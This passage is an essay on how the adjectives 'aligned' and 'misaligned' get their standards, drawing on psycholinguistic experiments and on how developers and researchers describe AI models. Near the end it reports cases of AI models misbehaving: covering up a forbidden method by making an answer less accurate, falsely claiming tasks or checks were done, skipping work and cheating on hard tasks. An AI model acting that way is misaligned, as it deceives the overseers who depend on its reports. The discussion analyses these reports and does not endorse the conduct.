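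Of the other three experiments, one dealt with "completely", one tracked eye movements and one dealt with "mostly". The eye movements showed that readers had trouble with phrases like "slightly clean" while they were still reading the sentence. This suggests that people use the standard in ordinary reading, not only when an experimenter asks for a judgment. The experiment on "mostly" used sentences like "The dishes are mostly dirty", which can mean either that the dishes have a lot of dirt on them or that most of the dishes are dirty. The adjective's standard seemed to influence which meaning people preferred, though Frazier and colleagues call this support only suggestive.

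The experiments are strong evidence that "clean" and "dirty" have different kinds of standard. But they did not include relative adjectives, so they cannot show how much either word differs from a relative adjective such as "tall".

### Where different people draw the line

Hansen and Chemla (2015), in *Color Adjectives, Standards and Thresholds*, adapted the puppet task for adults and found more variety. Forty-two people recruited online saw pairs of cartoon aliens and had to click on, say, "the tall alien", or on a button marked "Neither is!" or "Both are!" The aliens had the property to four degrees. For "tall", they filled a sixth, a third, two thirds or all of the height of the box around them.

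With "spotted" and "dirty", all 42 people followed the pattern for a minimum standard. They picked an alien with some spots over one with none, and usually answered "Both are!" when both had spots. With "tall" and "wide", they almost always picked the larger of the two largest aliens. But they answered "Neither is!" 52 per cent of the time for the two smallest and 35 per cent of the time for the middle pair, though Syrett and colleagues had predicted that listeners could always move a relative standard to fit the objects in view.

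People also differed from one another. Hansen and Chemla classed 29 of the 42 as willing to pick the larger alien in every pair, seven as refusing only with the smallest pair, and six as refusing with the middle pair too. They classified leniently, counting an answer as a person's choice if she gave it at least 40 per cent of the time.

The differences were greater for colour words. When the aliens differed in how much of their surface was, for example, blue, people fell into these groups:

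- 13 people accepted any alien that was at least a third blue, the smallest amount on offer.
- 9 people rejected an alien that was a third blue but accepted one that was two thirds blue.
- 10 people accepted only an alien that was completely blue.
- 10 people followed other patterns.

Most people in the first three groups used a standard that didn't change with the pair they saw, but they didn't all use the same one. Two people can therefore disagree about whether an alien is blue even if they see the same picture and have the same purpose.

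Hansen and Chemla propose that all gradable adjectives have the same structure, with a lower limit and an upper limit. In any context, the adjective is false of things below the lower limit and true of things above the upper limit. For example, someone who asks for "the tall soldier" when both toy soldiers are tiny may hear that neither is tall, and someone who asks for a photograph of "the tall tree" when both trees are giant sequoias may hear that both are. Between the limits, the standard depends on context. A purely relative adjective has its limits at opposite ends of the scale, while an absolute adjective has both limits at the same point, which is the top for "full" and the bottom for "spotted".

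On this proposal, an adjective can be partly absolute. The standard for "aligned" could vary with the job within a certain range, but a model that deceives a third of its users would not count as aligned for any job.

The evidence for the proposal is incomplete. The experiment did not find an upper limit for "tall", so the sequoias remain a thought experiment. The lower limit may also have appeared because people were comparing the short aliens with taller ones they had often seen on earlier screens. If so, refusals should have become more common as the experiment went on. They did for one pair, but other answers also changed over time, so Hansen and Chemla could not rule this explanation out.

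### From "taller" to "tall"

In a separate experiment, Hansen and Chemla asked 41 people about inferences with 18 adjectives, such as the inference from "more spotted" to "spotted". Participants generally accepted these inferences for minimum-standard adjectives and rejected them for relative ones, as linguists had predicted.

The results for the colour words resembled those for "spotted", which is strange, because many of the people who judged the aliens needed far more than a trace of colour. For someone who calls a thing red only if most of it is red, one object can be redder than another without being red. Hansen and Chemla suggest that participants failed to imagine two objects with very little red on them. People may make the same mistake with "aligned". Someone thinking of two fairly good models will find it natural to infer that the more aligned one is aligned, and may not consider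 two models that both deceive most of their users.

Hansen and Chemla also discuss Heather Burnett's observation that driving from Ottawa to Toronto can be more dangerous than flying and still not be dangerous. They take this as evidence that "dangerous" is relative. Rotstein and Winter could reply that context has raised the standard for "dangerous", which their rule allows, but even then the word behaves less simply than "spotted".

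Brasoveanu and Rett (2017), in *Evaluativity across adjective and construction types*, ran three experiments on when a sentence conveys that something passes the standard. Linguists had noticed that sentences can convey this even when the adjective isn't bare. "John is as short as Sue" suggests that both are short, while "John is as tall as Sue" does not suggest that either is tall. The experiments confirmed that relative and absolute adjectives differ, but the difference varied with the type of sentence, and the effect seemed to come in degrees.

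Most surprisingly, people were willing to conclude from "Sue is taller than Bill" that Sue is tall. This does not logically follow, and Brasoveanu and Rett conclude that such impressions sometimes come from what listeners read into a remark. In one of their tasks, Hansen and Chemla had asked a stricter question, whether the conclusion has to be true. Since people sometimes infer "tall" from "taller", their inferring "aligned" from "more aligned" would not by itself show that "aligned" has a minimum standard.

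### "Not large" and "not clean"

Another test uses negation. Relative opposites such as "large" and "small" leave a gap between them, while absolute ones such as "clean" and "dirty" should not. The linguist Laurence Horn argued that speakers use this gap to be polite, saying "not large" when they mean "small" because "small" sounds unkind. They have no such reason to say "not small" when they mean "large", so "not large" should suggest "small" more strongly than "not small" suggests "large". Absolute adjectives should not show this imbalance.

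Alexandropoulou and Gotzner (2024), in *The Interpretation of Relative and Absolute Adjectives Under Negation*, compared the two kinds of adjective using two groups of 60 people (56 and 55 after exclusions). One group read remarks with relative adjectives about things such as rooms and guessed how the speaker would rate each one, from 1 (tiny) to 5 (gigantic). The other group did the same with absolute adjectives, on scales such as filthy to pristine for hospitals. "Not large" was closer in meaning to "small" than "not small" was to "large", but there was no significant imbalance of this kind between "not clean" and "not dirty".

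We would expect this if the classes differ, but the evidence is not very strong. Alexandropoulou and Gotzner analysed the two groups separately, and a significant result in only one group does not by itself establish a difference between them. People also often gave middle ratings to both "not clean" and "not dirty", although a thing should be either clean or dirty if there is no gap between the two. Alexandropoulou and Gotzner suggest that people save the longer phrases with "not" for less typical cases, such as a T-shirt with a single spot, which is too clean to wash but too dirty to put back in the wardrobe. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results.

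Expectations about the objects may also matter. People expect hospitals to be clean, so they may hesitate to give a low rating to one described as "not clean", and they might have rated a toilet with the same description more harshly. If expectations can affect ratings in this way, perhaps they can explain the whole difference between relative and absolute adjectives.

### A model in which listeners infer the standard

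Lassiter and Goodman's model, in which the listener infers the standard from what she knows about the things under discussion, does explain it that way. In the version that Xiang and colleagues set out, a listener hears a remark u, such as "That pole is long", and estimates the pole's length d and the standard θ together:

P(d, θ | u) ∝ P(u | d, θ) × P(d) × P(θ)

The left side is the probability that the pole has length d and the standard is θ, given the remark, and ∝ means "is proportional to". P(d) is how common that length is among poles. P(θ) is the same for every standard, because the listener starts with no opinion about where the standard lies. P(u | d, θ) is the probability that a speaker would make the remark instead of staying silent. It is zero if the pole is shorter than the standard. Otherwise, it rises with how much the remark narrows down the pole's length and falls with the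 effort of speaking.

To find the probability of each standard, we add up the probabilities for all lengths. If G(θ) is the share of poles that reach the standard, the result is:

P(θ | u) ∝ G(θ) / (1 + (k × G(θ))^λ)

Here k increases with the effort of speaking, and λ measures how strongly the speaker prefers useful remarks. The top of the fraction is larger for low standards, because more poles meet them. The bottom is also larger for low standards, because they make the remark less informative, and this lowers the fraction's value.

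Suppose k is 2 and λ is 6, and poles come in five degrees of length. If the standard for "long" is degree 4, 30 per cent of the poles in the table below reach it, and that standard's score is 0.3 / (1 + 0.6^6), or about 0.29. If the standard is degree 3, 70 per cent reach it, and the score is 0.7 / (1 + 1.4^6), or about 0.08. Dividing each score by the total for all five degrees gives the probability that each degree is the standard.

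| Degree | Poles with this length | Probability that the standard for "long" is here | Poles with this straightness | Probability that the standard for "straight" is here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3% | 5% | 4% |
| 2 | 20% | 5% | 5% | 6% |
| 3 | 40% | 16% | 10% | 7% |
| 4 | 20% | 56% | 30% | 13% |
| 5 | 10% | 20% | 50% | 70% |

The standard for "long" is probably degree 4, though this is quite uncertain. The standard for "straight" is probably the top of the scale, because half of all poles are perfectly straight. The formula doesn't refer to the ends of a scale, so "straight" looks absolute only because so many poles cluster at one end.

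The standard therefore changes if the cluster disappears. Among pieces of driftwood, perhaps only one in ten is perfectly straight. If the others are spread out like the lengths in the table, the most probable standard for "straight" falls to degree 4. By the same reasoning, the standard for "aligned" would be at the top only if people thought that a large share of models never lapse, and it should be lower if they think that every model lapses now and then.

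A cluster can also be too large. Suppose 95 poles in 100 are perfectly straight, two have degree 4 and there is one at each lower degree. The probability that the standard is at the top falls to 23 per cent, barely more than for the other degrees, because the listener would learn almost nothing from the word "straight" wherever the standard was. She would still guess that the pole is perfectly straight, because nearly all are, but she would be unsure whether a slightly bent pole counts as straight.

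### How well the model fits

Xiang and colleagues found a similar difference between guesses and judgments when they tested the model. To estimate what people expect, they showed 97 participants sets of five pictures, such as candles of different heights, and asked which was most likely. Another 116 people marked all the pictures that a sentence like "It is tall" described. A third group of 135 read that a speaker had seen, for instance, a bent arrow, and guessed which of the five pictures the speaker had seen.

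The model accounted for 78 per cent of the variation in the guesses and 60 per cent in the judgments about what the sentences described. For maximum-standard adjectives such as "straight" and "full", the figures were 94 and 57 per cent. The model's standards for these words were too much like those of relative adjectives, whereas people seldom accepted any picture except the one at the top of the scale.

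The main objection to the model is that it predicts what listeners will expect an object to be like, but not when they will call the sentence true. "Is an AI model with one lapse aligned?" is a question about truth, so the model is weakest on the kind of question we most need it to answer. A related probabilistic model by Qing and Franke did better on the truth of maximum-standard adjectives, accounting for 83 per cent of the variation, but accounted for only 38 per cent for minimum-standard ones.

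The test has limits too. The model needs an estimate of what people expect, which is hard to measure. When Xiang and colleagues asked people to rate the likelihood of each picture with a slider, the answers were nearly the same for all pictures and all types of adjective. Using those ratings instead would change the model's predictions. The scale is also coarse, with only five pictures, so even the second-highest degree may be visibly short of the maximum.

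The theory of fixed standards has a weakness of its own. If "bent" just means "having some bend", a speaker who calls an arrow bent says only that it isn't perfectly straight, but listeners usually expect more of a bend than that. Xiang and colleagues suggest that convention may determine when the sentence is true, and that listeners work out how bent the arrow is by reasoning about the speaker. Their first model combining the two ideas predicted people's guesses no better than Qing and Franke's model did on its own.

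### Words that are still settling

English speakers have had centuries to agree on what counts as "full", but they began calling AI models "aligned" much more recently. The experiments suggest several ways the standard for "aligned" might settle.

One way to learn whether a new adjective is absolute or relative is from the adverbs people use with it. Syrett (2007), in *Learning about the Structure of Scales*, taught invented adjectives to children aged two and a half. Those who heard the new word after "completely" took it to describe an absolute property, and those who heard it after "very" took it to describe a relative one. When the word came with no adverb, or with the made-up adverb "penticly", children chose at random. Syrett and Lidz (2010), in *30-Month-Olds Use the Distribution and Meaning of Adverbs to Interpret Novel Adjectives*, report that adverbs in ordinary language occur with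 adjectives in patterns strong enough to sort the adjectives by type of scale. If adults learn technical words in a similar way, readers who often see "completely aligned" may come to treat "aligned" as absolute, like "straight", while those who often see "very aligned" may treat it as relative, like "tall".

An adjective can go with "completely" and still have a standard below the top of its scale. Hansen and Chemla give the example of "reliable". A car can be completely reliable, so the scale has a top, but people also call cars reliable that have occasionally broken down. This is an exception to Interpretive Economy, and "aligned" could become another.

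How strictly people apply an adjective may also depend on the examples they have seen. The children who had already seen a full jar were much less willing to hand over a partly filled one. Nobody can point to an AI model that is known never to lapse, so people who learn the word "aligned" have no such example to compare other models with. Under the probabilistic model, the standard for "aligned" would also shift as AI models changed, becoming stricter if many of them came to behave perfectly, even if nobody redefined the word.

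In Qing and Franke's model, a community gradually adopts the standards that best help listeners work out what speakers mean. Until that happens with "aligned", people may differ as they did over the blue aliens. Some may think a single lapse is enough to stop an AI model from being aligned, and others that it only has to behave well most of the time. Asking each person to judge several AI models with different lapse rates would show which standard that person uses, but averaging many people's answers could hide the disagreement.

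## What the tests say about "aligned" and "misaligned"

If people learn the standard for a new word partly from its adverbs, the adverbs they already use with "aligned" should be evidence of its standard. Kennedy and McNally noticed that adjectives formed from verbs, as "aligned" is, differ in whether they go with "well", "much" or "very". People say "well acquainted", "much needed" and "very surprised", but swapping the adverbs sounds wrong. Kennedy and McNally counted such combinations in the British National Corpus, a collection of about 100 million words.

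| Adjective | With "very" | With "much" | With "well" |
|---|---|---|---|
| interested | 335 | 10 | 0 |
| worried | 192 | 0 | 0 |
| surprised | 151 | 1 | 0 |
| frightened | 92 | 0 | 0 |
| needed | 0 | 211 | 2 |
| appreciated | 0 | 124 | 12 |
| criticised | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| praised | 0 | 17 | 1 |
| documented | 0 | 1 | 213 |
| educated | 3 | 0 | 78 |
| protected | 2 | 0 | 58 |
| acquainted | 0 | 0 | 56 |

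Adjectives that take "very" are relative. Those that take "much", such as "praised", have a minimum standard, so "The film was not praised, but one critic said good things about it" is a contradiction. Those that take "well", such as "documented", have a scale with both a top and a bottom, so a case can also be half documented.

Kennedy and McNally did not count "aligned" or "misaligned", so the evidence has to come from individual sentences. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's April 2026 report on the model, calls it "exceptionally well aligned in its average-case behavior". The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), complains that the company's descriptions of two earlier models would lead readers to expect them to be "very well-aligned". Both examples use "well", and "much aligned" sounds wrong, so "aligned" seems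 to belong with "acquainted" and "protected", whose scales have two ends. This evidence does not show where on the scale the standard is.

### "Very aligned"

People who discuss AI also say "very aligned", without "well", and this is harder to reconcile with a maximum standard. Kennedy and McNally follow an analysis by the linguist Ewan Klein, on which "very tall" means roughly "tall even among the tall". Suppose five basketball players are 190, 195, 200, 205 and 210 centimetres tall, and being tall means being above average. The average is 200, so the last two are tall. The average of those two is 207.5, so only the last is very tall. "Very" raises the standard by narrowing the comparison class to the tall players. The standard for an absolute adjective is an end of its scale whatever the comparison class, so narrowing the class changes nothing. Kennedy and McNally conclude that this is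 why "very" sounds odd with such adjectives. If "aligned" meant "never lapses", "very aligned" should sound odd too.

When a waiter calls a restaurant "very empty", he is using "empty" loosely, as with "full" in "very full", and the restaurant still has a few diners in it. "Very aligned" sounds like higher praise than "aligned", just as "very tall" means more than "tall". If it worked like "very empty", it would suggest that the model was not quite aligned.

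The loose use also disappears when precision matters. In one of Kennedy and McNally's examples, an experimenter who has drained a beaker cannot report, "This beaker is very empty, so we're ready to use it." But an engineer could say, "This model is very aligned, so we can let it make payments," even if the decision is rash. Both comparisons suggest that context sets the threshold for "aligned".

Greenblatt calls current models "pretty misaligned", and in a comment on *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* an employee of an AI company admits to sometimes calling them "pretty aligned". These uses are less informative because "pretty" fits both relative and minimum-standard adjectives, as in "pretty tall" and "pretty dirty". "Pretty full" is normal too, though it usually suggests that some room is left.

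### What "well aligned" and "best-aligned" imply

"Well" does more than strengthen an adjective. Kennedy and McNally point out that we can call a detective "very well acquainted" with the facts but not "completely well acquainted" with them, which suggests that adding "well" produces a new, relative adjective. They derive the meaning of "well" from "good". If e is the event in which x came to have its degree of the property, then "x is well acquainted" is true if good(e) ≥ s, where s is a standard set by context. The detective is well acquainted with the facts if, for instance, he studied them thoroughly by the standards of detectives.

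"Well aligned" should therefore have a relative standard, whatever kind of standard "aligned" has. So the phrase "exceptionally well aligned" does not show that "aligned" on its own is relative.

A well aligned model does not have to be aligned either. On Kennedy and McNally's account, "well" presupposes only that the thing has some degree of the property. Some degree is enough to count as "acquainted", so even a detective who is not well acquainted with the facts is acquainted with them. "Loaded" requires more than that, so a foreman watching men load hay onto a truck can say that the hay is well loaded so far, although it is not yet loaded.

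Anthropic calls Mythos Preview exceptionally well aligned and mentions its "still-imperfect alignment" in the same sentence. This is consistent if "aligned" is like "loaded", but just as consistent if "aligned" has a threshold. The invented sentence "It is well aligned so far, but it isn't aligned yet" is a better test. It is passable from a developer halfway through training a model but strange about a finished one, so it gives the maximum view only a little support.

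"Best-aligned" implies even less. If Sam is "more well able to cope" than his brother, then Sam is well able to cope, but if he is "better able to cope", Kennedy and McNally observe, it follows only that he is able to cope to some degree. "Best-aligned" is the superlative of "better aligned", so the best-aligned of several models may still be badly aligned, as long as it has some alignment and more of it than the others.

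The post *Excerpts and notes on mythos model card* quotes Anthropic's statement that Mythos Preview is its best-aligned model "by a significant margin" but probably also poses its greatest alignment-related risk. Both can be true because a more capable model can do more damage when it lapses, much as a more skilled climbing guide takes clients to more dangerous places. In its risk report on the same model, Anthropic also calls it the best-aligned so far, and says that it can sometimes use "concerning actions" to get round obstacles. These statements are consistent, because a model can be the best-aligned so far without being aligned.

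Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 again calls Mythos Preview "our best-aligned model", and in July 2026 Anthropic called Claude Opus 5 its "most aligned model to date" on an automated audit. All these phrases grade or rank a model, but we want to know the standard for saying simply "This model is aligned".

### "Completely", "mostly", "almost" and "slightly"

We mostly have to invent sentences to test the bare adjective "aligned". "This model is completely aligned, though you could make it more aligned" is a contradiction, and so is the same sentence with "perfectly", so the scale of alignment has a top. But "This model is aligned, though not perfectly" sounds normal, which suggests that a model can count as aligned without reaching the top.

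A defender of the maximum can reply that people also call a petrol tank full when they could still top it off. To avoid such loose talk, Kennedy and McNally test words that people rarely use loosely, such as "complete". Someone who says, "The paper is complete. I just have to write the conclusion," seems to be correcting herself. An invented sentence about a model has a similar effect: "The model is aligned. We just have to stop it lying to customers." The effect is much weaker with "We just have to stop it misreading the odd instruction." So whether "aligned" seems strict depends on the kind of lapse.

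"Completely misaligned" is also normal, but it doesn't show that misalignment has a maximum. A speaker can call one model completely misaligned and add that another is even more misaligned, so "completely" is only an intensifier here.

"Mostly" should need a scale with two ends. Kennedy and McNally define a thing as mostly full if its degree d is closer to the top of the scale S than to the bottom, or max(S) − d < d − min(S). People ordinarily say "mostly aligned" but not "mostly long", which agrees with the evidence from "well".

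But "mostly" can also mean that most of the parts fit the description, as when "The dishes are mostly dirty" means that most of the dishes are dirty. Similarly, a mostly aligned model may be one that acts as intended in most of its tasks. The scale then runs from "no tasks" to "all tasks", so "mostly" would fit whatever the standard for each task was.

The test with "partially" seems to support the view that "aligned" means aligned to the maximum degree, since a partially aligned model does not sound like an aligned one. But this test works only for words we already know to be absolute.

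"Aligned" and "misaligned" follow the same pattern as "safe" and "dangerous" when combined with "almost" and "slightly". "Almost aligned" and "slightly misaligned" are normal, while "almost misaligned" and "slightly aligned" are odd. "Slightly misaligned" is the most useful of the four because "slightly" is normally odd with relative adjectives such as "long", which suggests that "misaligned" has a minimum standard.

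"Much misaligned" is not acceptable; people say "badly misaligned" instead. This counts only slightly against a minimum standard, because Kennedy and McNally claim that adjectives that take "much" have minimum standards, not that all minimum-standard adjectives take "much".

### Aligned by the standards of language models

An adjective with a fixed standard should not need a comparison class. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz uses one when he writes in *Claude Mythos* (2026) that Mythos Preview looks "highly aligned" for practical purposes and "by the standards of LLMs" (large language models). He adds that it takes the same kinds of overeager or mistaken action as earlier models, but less often.

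"By the standards of LLMs" favours a threshold. "For practical purposes" favours an exact standard, since people use it to excuse a departure from one. A theatre with three people in it is empty for practical purposes, but it would be strange to call a man tall for practical purposes. "Highly" complicates the test, because the comparison with other models may set the standard for "highly aligned" but not for "aligned". The invented sentence "It's aligned for a language model" avoids this problem by leaving out "highly". It is a little unusual but easy to understand, unlike "It's straight for a ruler", which seems to imply that rulers usually aren't straight.

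### What follows from what

The invented sentence "It isn't misaligned, but it isn't aligned either" makes sense. One could say it of a model that has learned to predict text but has not yet been trained in how to treat users. This suggests that "aligned" and "misaligned" are unlike "closed" and "open", since a door that is not open must be closed.

This gap may have a simpler cause than the similar one between "long" and "short". "Misaligned" suggests that something is aligned wrongly, and "unaligned" that it is not aligned. Similarly, a person who has heard nothing about a subject is uninformed about it, but not misinformed. The strict opposite of "aligned" may therefore be "unaligned", in which case we can learn little about the standard from the gap.

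Comparatives are a better test. If "aligned" has a maximum standard and model A is more aligned than model B, then B is not aligned. In a June 2026 system card, Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos 5 "shows more aligned behavior than models from other developers". Readers are unlikely to take this to mean that no other developer has a model that behaves in an aligned way. The same system card rates Mythos 5 as slightly less aligned than Mythos Preview, so under a maximum standard Mythos 5 would not be aligned either.

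The invented sentence "Both models are aligned, but A is more aligned" sounds as normal as saying that two treatments are safe but one is safer. Someone who holds that "aligned" means maximally aligned can again reply that the scale becomes finer halfway through the sentence, but this reply has the same difficulties that Siu raised about "clean".

"Misaligned" gives the opposite result. Greenblatt suggests that a model as a whole could be "importantly more misaligned than the persona" (the character it presents to users), and it seems to follow that the model is misaligned. In invented examples, "A is more misaligned than B, but neither is misaligned" sounds like a contradiction, whereas "A is less aligned than B, but both are aligned" is fine. This supports a minimum standard for "misaligned" and a threshold for "aligned". The evidence is not conclusive, because Hansen and Chemla's participants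 accepted similar inferences about colour adjectives, which many people apply only well above the minimum degree.

Suppose a manager has two models, one that deceives one user in three and one that deceives one in ten, and asks a colleague to "use the aligned one". The colleague may guess which she means, but he could fairly answer that neither is aligned. The request sounds much more natural if the better model deceives only one user in a million. "Aligned" resembles "full" here, assuming people will accept a nearly full jar as "the full one". "Long" is more flexible, since "the long one" can refer to the longer of two short rods.

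"Shut down the misaligned one" gives a less clear result. If one model deceives one user in three and the other deceives one in ten, the colleague will ask which one she means, as he would if she asked for the spotted disc when both had spots. But if the rates are one in three and one in a million, he will know which one she means. A strict minimum standard does not predict that he will know, because both models would still be misaligned.

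### One more lapse in a million

Suppose we line up models so that the first never lapses and each later one lapses once more per million tasks than the one before it. If the model with 300 lapses per million is aligned, it seems undeniable that the one with 301 is too. But the model 500,000 steps after the first lapses in half its tasks, and it is plainly not aligned.

With "straight", a speaker can reject the first step by saying that she means perfectly straight. Someone could also say, "By 'aligned' I mean never lapsing, so only the first model counts." This makes sense, but it sounds more like redefining the word than insisting on its existing meaning. People who want to be this strict usually say "perfectly aligned".

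Speakers also have little opportunity to practise the strict use. Anyone can hold two rods side by side and see which is bent. But to be 95 per cent confident that a model lapses less than once in a million tasks, a tester needs to see about three million tasks without a lapse, since 0.999999^3,000,000 is about 0.05. Even that would not show that the rate is zero. A word can have a standard that is hard to check, but speakers have difficulty settling on a standard if they almost never see anything meet it.

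A maximum standard does better with the invented sentence "We need an aligned model, but this one deceives once in a million tasks." A speaker can reasonably reject a rod by saying, "We need a straight one, but this has a tiny bend." She can't reasonably say, "We need a long one, but this is a millimetre shorter than that one," unless she first says what length she needs. The sentence about the model sounds reasonable if the model will run a power station and fussy if it will draft emails, which a threshold that rises with the stakes can also explain. But the speaker can complain about a single deception in a million tasks without first naming an acceptable rate, and this makes "aligned" more like "straight" than "long".

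Early versions of Anthropic's Mythos Preview are a real case close to this one. Anthropic's monitoring found that they clearly covered up what they had done in fewer than one in a million transcripts from Claude Code, its programming tool. In one cover-up found during internal testing, a model got the exact answer to a question by a forbidden method, then reasoned that the answer it submitted should not be too accurate. Anthropic changed the training with such behaviour in mind, but it also judged that, based on their inclinations alone, these early versions posed less risk than the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6.

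A cover-up at this rate is clearly an instance of misalignment, but whether it makes the model misaligned is less clear. Anthropic also uses "misaligned" for intentions, drives and goals. The invented sentence "It did one misaligned thing, but it isn't a misaligned model" sounds fine. A whole model therefore seems to need more than the minimum degree of misalignment to count as "misaligned", although "slightly misaligned" suggested otherwise.

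### Wheels, text and allies

"Align" originally meant to bring things into a line, and the older spatial sense of "aligned" is much stricter. It behaves like "straight" on almost every test. If one line of a column of text sticks out, the column is not aligned. "Very aligned margins" and "Both margins are aligned, but the left one is more aligned" both sound odd. If two columns are supposed to line up and are not misaligned, they are aligned.

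A carmaker specifies the angles of the wheels and how far each may vary, and mechanics count wheels within that range as aligned. This standard is closer to the one for "late", which people set by agreeing on a time, than to an ideal line. But mechanics have an exact limit to work with, and most people who discuss AI models have no such limit in mind.

Kennedy and McNally's rule for adjectives formed from verbs also fits the spatial sense better. With "cut", which has a maximum standard, "The grass is half cut" and "Half of the grass is cut" imply each other. "The text is half aligned" and "Half of the text is aligned" also imply each other.

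When applied to models, "aligned" behaves like "acquainted". "Part of the model is aligned with our values" is as odd as "Part of Beck is acquainted with the facts". A model that is partially aligned with our values is aligned with some of them, just as someone partially acquainted with the facts is acquainted with some of them. By the rule, "aligned" should then have a minimum standard, and a model that shared just one of our values would be aligned with our values, which hardly anyone would accept. The rule works for text but not for models, so we cannot infer the standard for models from the verb "align".

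Other words lose their exact standard when people use them figuratively. A door is not normally "very open", but Kennedy and McNally's examples include a head of department who is very open to suggestions and a diner who is very full but has saved room for dessert. They connect this with the linguist Dwight Bolinger's observation that "very" goes with essential qualities and not accidental ones. A wheel's alignment is accidental in this sense, because one pothole can change it. People tend to talk about a model's alignment as part of its character, which may be why "very aligned" sounds natural.

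"Aligned" may have lost its exact standard before anyone applied it to AI. People have long called governments and business partners aligned, and "The two governments are aligned, though they disagree about fishing" (an invented example) sounds normal. If AI researchers took the word from this use rather than from its use for wheels, its standard was already loose.

### Two senses or one used loosely

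The table lists the main results. All the examples are invented except those from Anthropic and Mowshowitz.

| Test | Example | Judgment | What it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| "well" | "exceptionally well aligned" (Anthropic) | normal | a scale with two ends |
| "very" | "This model is very aligned." | normal | threshold |
| "completely" | "It's completely aligned, but could be more aligned." | contradiction | a scale with a top |
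| "mostly" | "It's mostly aligned." | normal | a scale with two ends, or a count of tasks |
| "almost" | "almost aligned", "almost misaligned" | only the first is normal | maximum for "aligned" |
| "slightly" | "slightly aligned", "slightly misaligned" | only the second is normal | minimum for "misaligned" |
| comparison class | "by the standards of LLMs" (Mowshowitz) | normal | threshold |
| gap | "It isn't misaligned, but it isn't aligned either." | acceptable | threshold, or words that are not exact opposites |
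| "more aligned" | "Both are aligned, but A is more aligned." | normal | threshold |
| "more misaligned" | "A is more misaligned than B, but neither is misaligned." | contradiction | minimum for "misaligned" |
| "the aligned one" | a request with two flawed models in view | works if one is nearly flawless | a standard near the top |
| small steps | one more lapse per million tasks | no step is easy to reject | threshold |
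| strict demand | "We need an aligned model, but this one deceives once in a million tasks." | reasonable for risky jobs | maximum, slightly |
| one bad act | "It did one misaligned thing, but it isn't a misaligned model." | acceptable | threshold for "misaligned" |

The test results for "aligned" conflict. The tests with "very" and "more aligned" support a threshold, while the test with "almost" and the strict demand support a maximum. "Misaligned" has a minimum standard by some tests, but one misaligned act does not seem enough to make a whole model misaligned.

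One explanation is that "aligned" has a single, exact sense that people use loosely. This accounts for the strict demand, but it implies that "very aligned" and "Both are aligned" are loose talk. Kennedy and McNally leave open how a word like "full" can combine with "very". The word may not specify which kind of standard applies, it may have acquired a second meaning, or hearers may reinterpret it when "very" would otherwise make no sense. Reinterpretation cannot be the whole explanation for "aligned", because the invented sentence "This model is aligned, and so is that one, which lapses less often" is fine even though it has no adverb that forces hearers to reinterpret the word.

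We should also expect people who use a word loosely to retract it when pressed. The owner of a slightly bent pool cue will admit to an engineer that it isn't really straight. Someone who has called a model aligned and then hears about one deception in a million tasks may withdraw the word, but she may also say, "I didn't mean that it was perfect," which is how people defend "reliable" but not "straight".

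The other explanation is that "aligned" has two senses, and a promising division is between a model's goals and its general behaviour. Greenblatt calls current models misaligned "in a mundane behavioral sense", because they exaggerate what they have achieved and stop before they have finished, but he doubts that they have coherent misaligned goals. Anthropic similarly finds no significant evidence of such goals in Mythos Preview, though it reports that the model still takes reckless shortcuts when little is at stake. The word also has a spatial sense, which is certainly different from the AI sense, since "The car's wheels and its software are both aligned" sounds like a pun. But people discussing models don't use the spatial sense, so it cannot explain the conflict.

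The two senses seem to have different standards. "The model is aligned, but it secretly wants to take over the company" sounds like a contradiction even if the model hardly ever acts on that wish, while "The model is aligned, but it sometimes takes a careless shortcut" does not. Deception sounds worse than a misread instruction in these tests, perhaps because people take it as a sign of a hidden goal. A difference in sense explains the conflict better than loose use does, because a speaker who means the behavioural sense is not using the other one loosely.

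A single sense with several dimensions could produce much the same pattern, if it were strict about hidden goals and lenient about shortcuts. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers could ask people whether each of two models is aligned: one that has a hidden goal but never acts on it, and one that has no hidden goal but often makes mistakes. If "aligned" has two senses, many people should want to know which is meant before they answer. If it has only one, they should be willing to answer straight away, even if they disagree with each other.

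## How the standard shapes disputes about partly aligned models

Two people who apply different standards to "aligned" can disagree about whether a model is aligned even if they expect it to behave in exactly the same way. They can check whether this is their problem by each saying, without using the word, what the model will do, on which tasks, how often and with what results. If their predictions match, they disagree only about the standard. If the predictions differ, they disagree about the model's behavior, and defining "aligned" won't settle that.

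### "Pretty well aligned" and "pretty misaligned"

In November 2025 Evan Hubinger, who leads the alignment stress-testing team at Anthropic, wrote that most current language models were "pretty well aligned" but had some issues. Five months later Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*.

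Greenblatt's evidence comes mostly from his own work with Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. He gave Opus 4.5 a small research project, and it often skipped substantial parts without mentioning this in its report. Another time, a model ran a script to set up new computers. The script failed, but the model reported that the task was done and mentioned the failure only when Greenblatt asked. He also required models to say they had worked through a list of requirements before they could finish, and they sometimes said so falsely. On certain very hard tasks that no program could grade, he saw Opus 4.6 cheat well over half the time. If a human colleague behaved like this, he would consider them pathologically dishonest, though he warns that the comparison with people has limits.

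Greenblatt also says he uses models in an unusual way. He gives them very hard tasks whose results are difficult to check, and often leaves them to work on their own for a long time. He expects fewer problems when a programmer works closely with a model on ordinary software.

This difference in use alone could produce both verdicts. Suppose a model misreports its work in 1 per cent of ordinary tasks and 60 per cent of very hard ones. A programmer whose tasks are 5 per cent very hard will find misreporting in 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 60, or about 4 per cent of tasks. A researcher whose tasks are 80 per cent very hard will find it in about 48 per cent. The programmer may call the model pretty well aligned and the researcher may call it pretty misaligned. They would still disagree if they both accepted that an aligned model misreports fewer than one task in ten, because they would be counting different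 tasks. A usable standard has to specify which tasks count as well as how many lapses are too many.

In the example, the dispute ends once the two agree on the tasks. The real dispute is harder to resolve, because Greenblatt found the models much more misaligned than Anthropic's reports had led him to expect, and he thinks his unusual use explains only part of the gap. He suspects that Anthropic has fitted its models too closely to its own measurements and staff's experience, and that commercial incentives may have influenced the reports. These claims concern how well a company's tests predict what its models do elsewhere, and people could check them without using the word "aligned".

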